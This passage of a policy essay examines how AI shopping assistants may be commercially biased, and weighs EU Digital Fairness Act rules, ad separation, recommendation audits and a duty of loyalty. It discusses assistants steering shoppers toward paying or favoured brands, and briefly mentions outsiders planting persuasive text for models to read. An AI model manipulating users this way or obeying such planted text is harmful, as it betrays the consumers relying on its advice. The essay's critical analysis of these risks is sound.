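On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation. In the explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission observes that the old framework predates influencer marketing and personalisation. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, goes through the text article by article. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The comparable rule in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, so the change would remove the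 argument over whether a chat assistant is one. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after they enter into force.

Under the proposal, influencers would have to mark every paid communication with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The rule fits chatbots poorly because the proposal defines influencers as traders who exploit their popularity with an audience. But fixed wording would suit chatbots well, since it would keep operators from inventing friendlier terms.

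Critics doubt that the proposal does enough about AI. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect people well when AI agents are involved. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new prohibitions, which the Commission expects to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but argues that the EU still leaves too much of the work to users. Her complaint applies to every option in the table, because each gives the shopper another sentence to read without changing the operator's interest.

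### Changing the incentives

Structural remedies act on the operator instead. The simplest is to keep advertisements out of answers, as the large chat assistants mostly say they do. It is then clear what an advertising label applies to, and the shopper can skip that block. An operator could also have the assistant finish its answer before the advertising system chooses an advertisement, and could keep advertisers' names away from the part of the software that ranks products, much as Cleo keeps ranking apart from conversation.

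Keeping advertisements separate from answers stops only the influence of advertisers who pay. Qiu and Mei point out that commercial influence can also come from a platform that favours its own products, or from outsiders who plant persuasive text where a model will read it. They treat paid advertising as a matter for disclosure, favouritism as one for competition law, and planted text as one for platform security.

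An outside audit could test whether commercial arrangements affect an assistant's recommendations by comparing what it recommends with and without them. Auditors would not have to decide which headphones are best, so they would avoid most of EFF's objection to government rulings on accuracy. The audit need not require an impractical number of conversations. Detecting a rise in a brand's share of recommendations from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 conversations with each version, and auditors could pool many brands to look for smaller shifts.

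Access is the harder part, because auditors would need the operator to run both versions and show them its contracts, instructions and training data, much of which companies regard as secret. California has required something similar for another purpose. A law signed in September makes chatbot developers submit to independent audits of how they protect children, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A company the size of OpenAI could easily pay for such audits, but a small shop with a rented chatbot might not be able to. The 50,000-user threshold in the House bill would be one way to spare small operators.

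The most ambitious remedy is a duty of loyalty, which would require the operator to put the user's interests before its own. Owens and Law (2026) argue for it in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, written for Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group. The law of agency imposes duties on people who act for others, such as lawyers, brokers and financial advisers, and Owens and Law see no reason to exempt software that does the same job. They cite a statement to investors by Walmart's chief executive that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than others. That figure is weaker evidence of Sparky's influence than they suggest, because people with long shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help.

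They also answer the objection that loyalty is too complicated to specify for an AI. If a company cannot ensure that its agent acts in good faith, they argue, that is a reason not to release it. This is persuasive when the operator has acted deliberately, because a company knows whether it has sold placement in its assistant's answers or instructed the assistant to favour a brand, even if it understands little about the model. It is less persuasive for tendencies that nobody intended, such as the preference for famous brands. No company could promise that its assistant always serves each user best, since there is no single correct way to weigh a headphone's comfort against its battery life.

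A workable duty would therefore have to regulate the operator's conduct. It could forbid hidden instructions that work against the user and payments that depend on what the assistant recommends, without regulating which headphones it chooses. Human agents are a less reassuring model than Owens and Law imply when they write that an estate agent cannot represent both buyer and seller. Many American states allow this if both consent, so the law of agency also relies on disclosure.

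The duty would make little sense for a shop's own chatbot, which works for the shop as its sales staff do. It would suit general assistants, but the two are getting harder to tell apart now that OpenAI is testing advertisers' own chatbots inside ChatGPT. The law would at least have to stop a seller's chatbot from presenting itself as an independent adviser.

A strict duty would also rule out commissions, and perhaps advertising if it gave the operator a reason to prolong the search. Most people in PSE Consulting's survey did not choose to pay for an impartial assistant, so operators might withdraw shopping advice from free plans, which would hurt the people who choose worst on their own.
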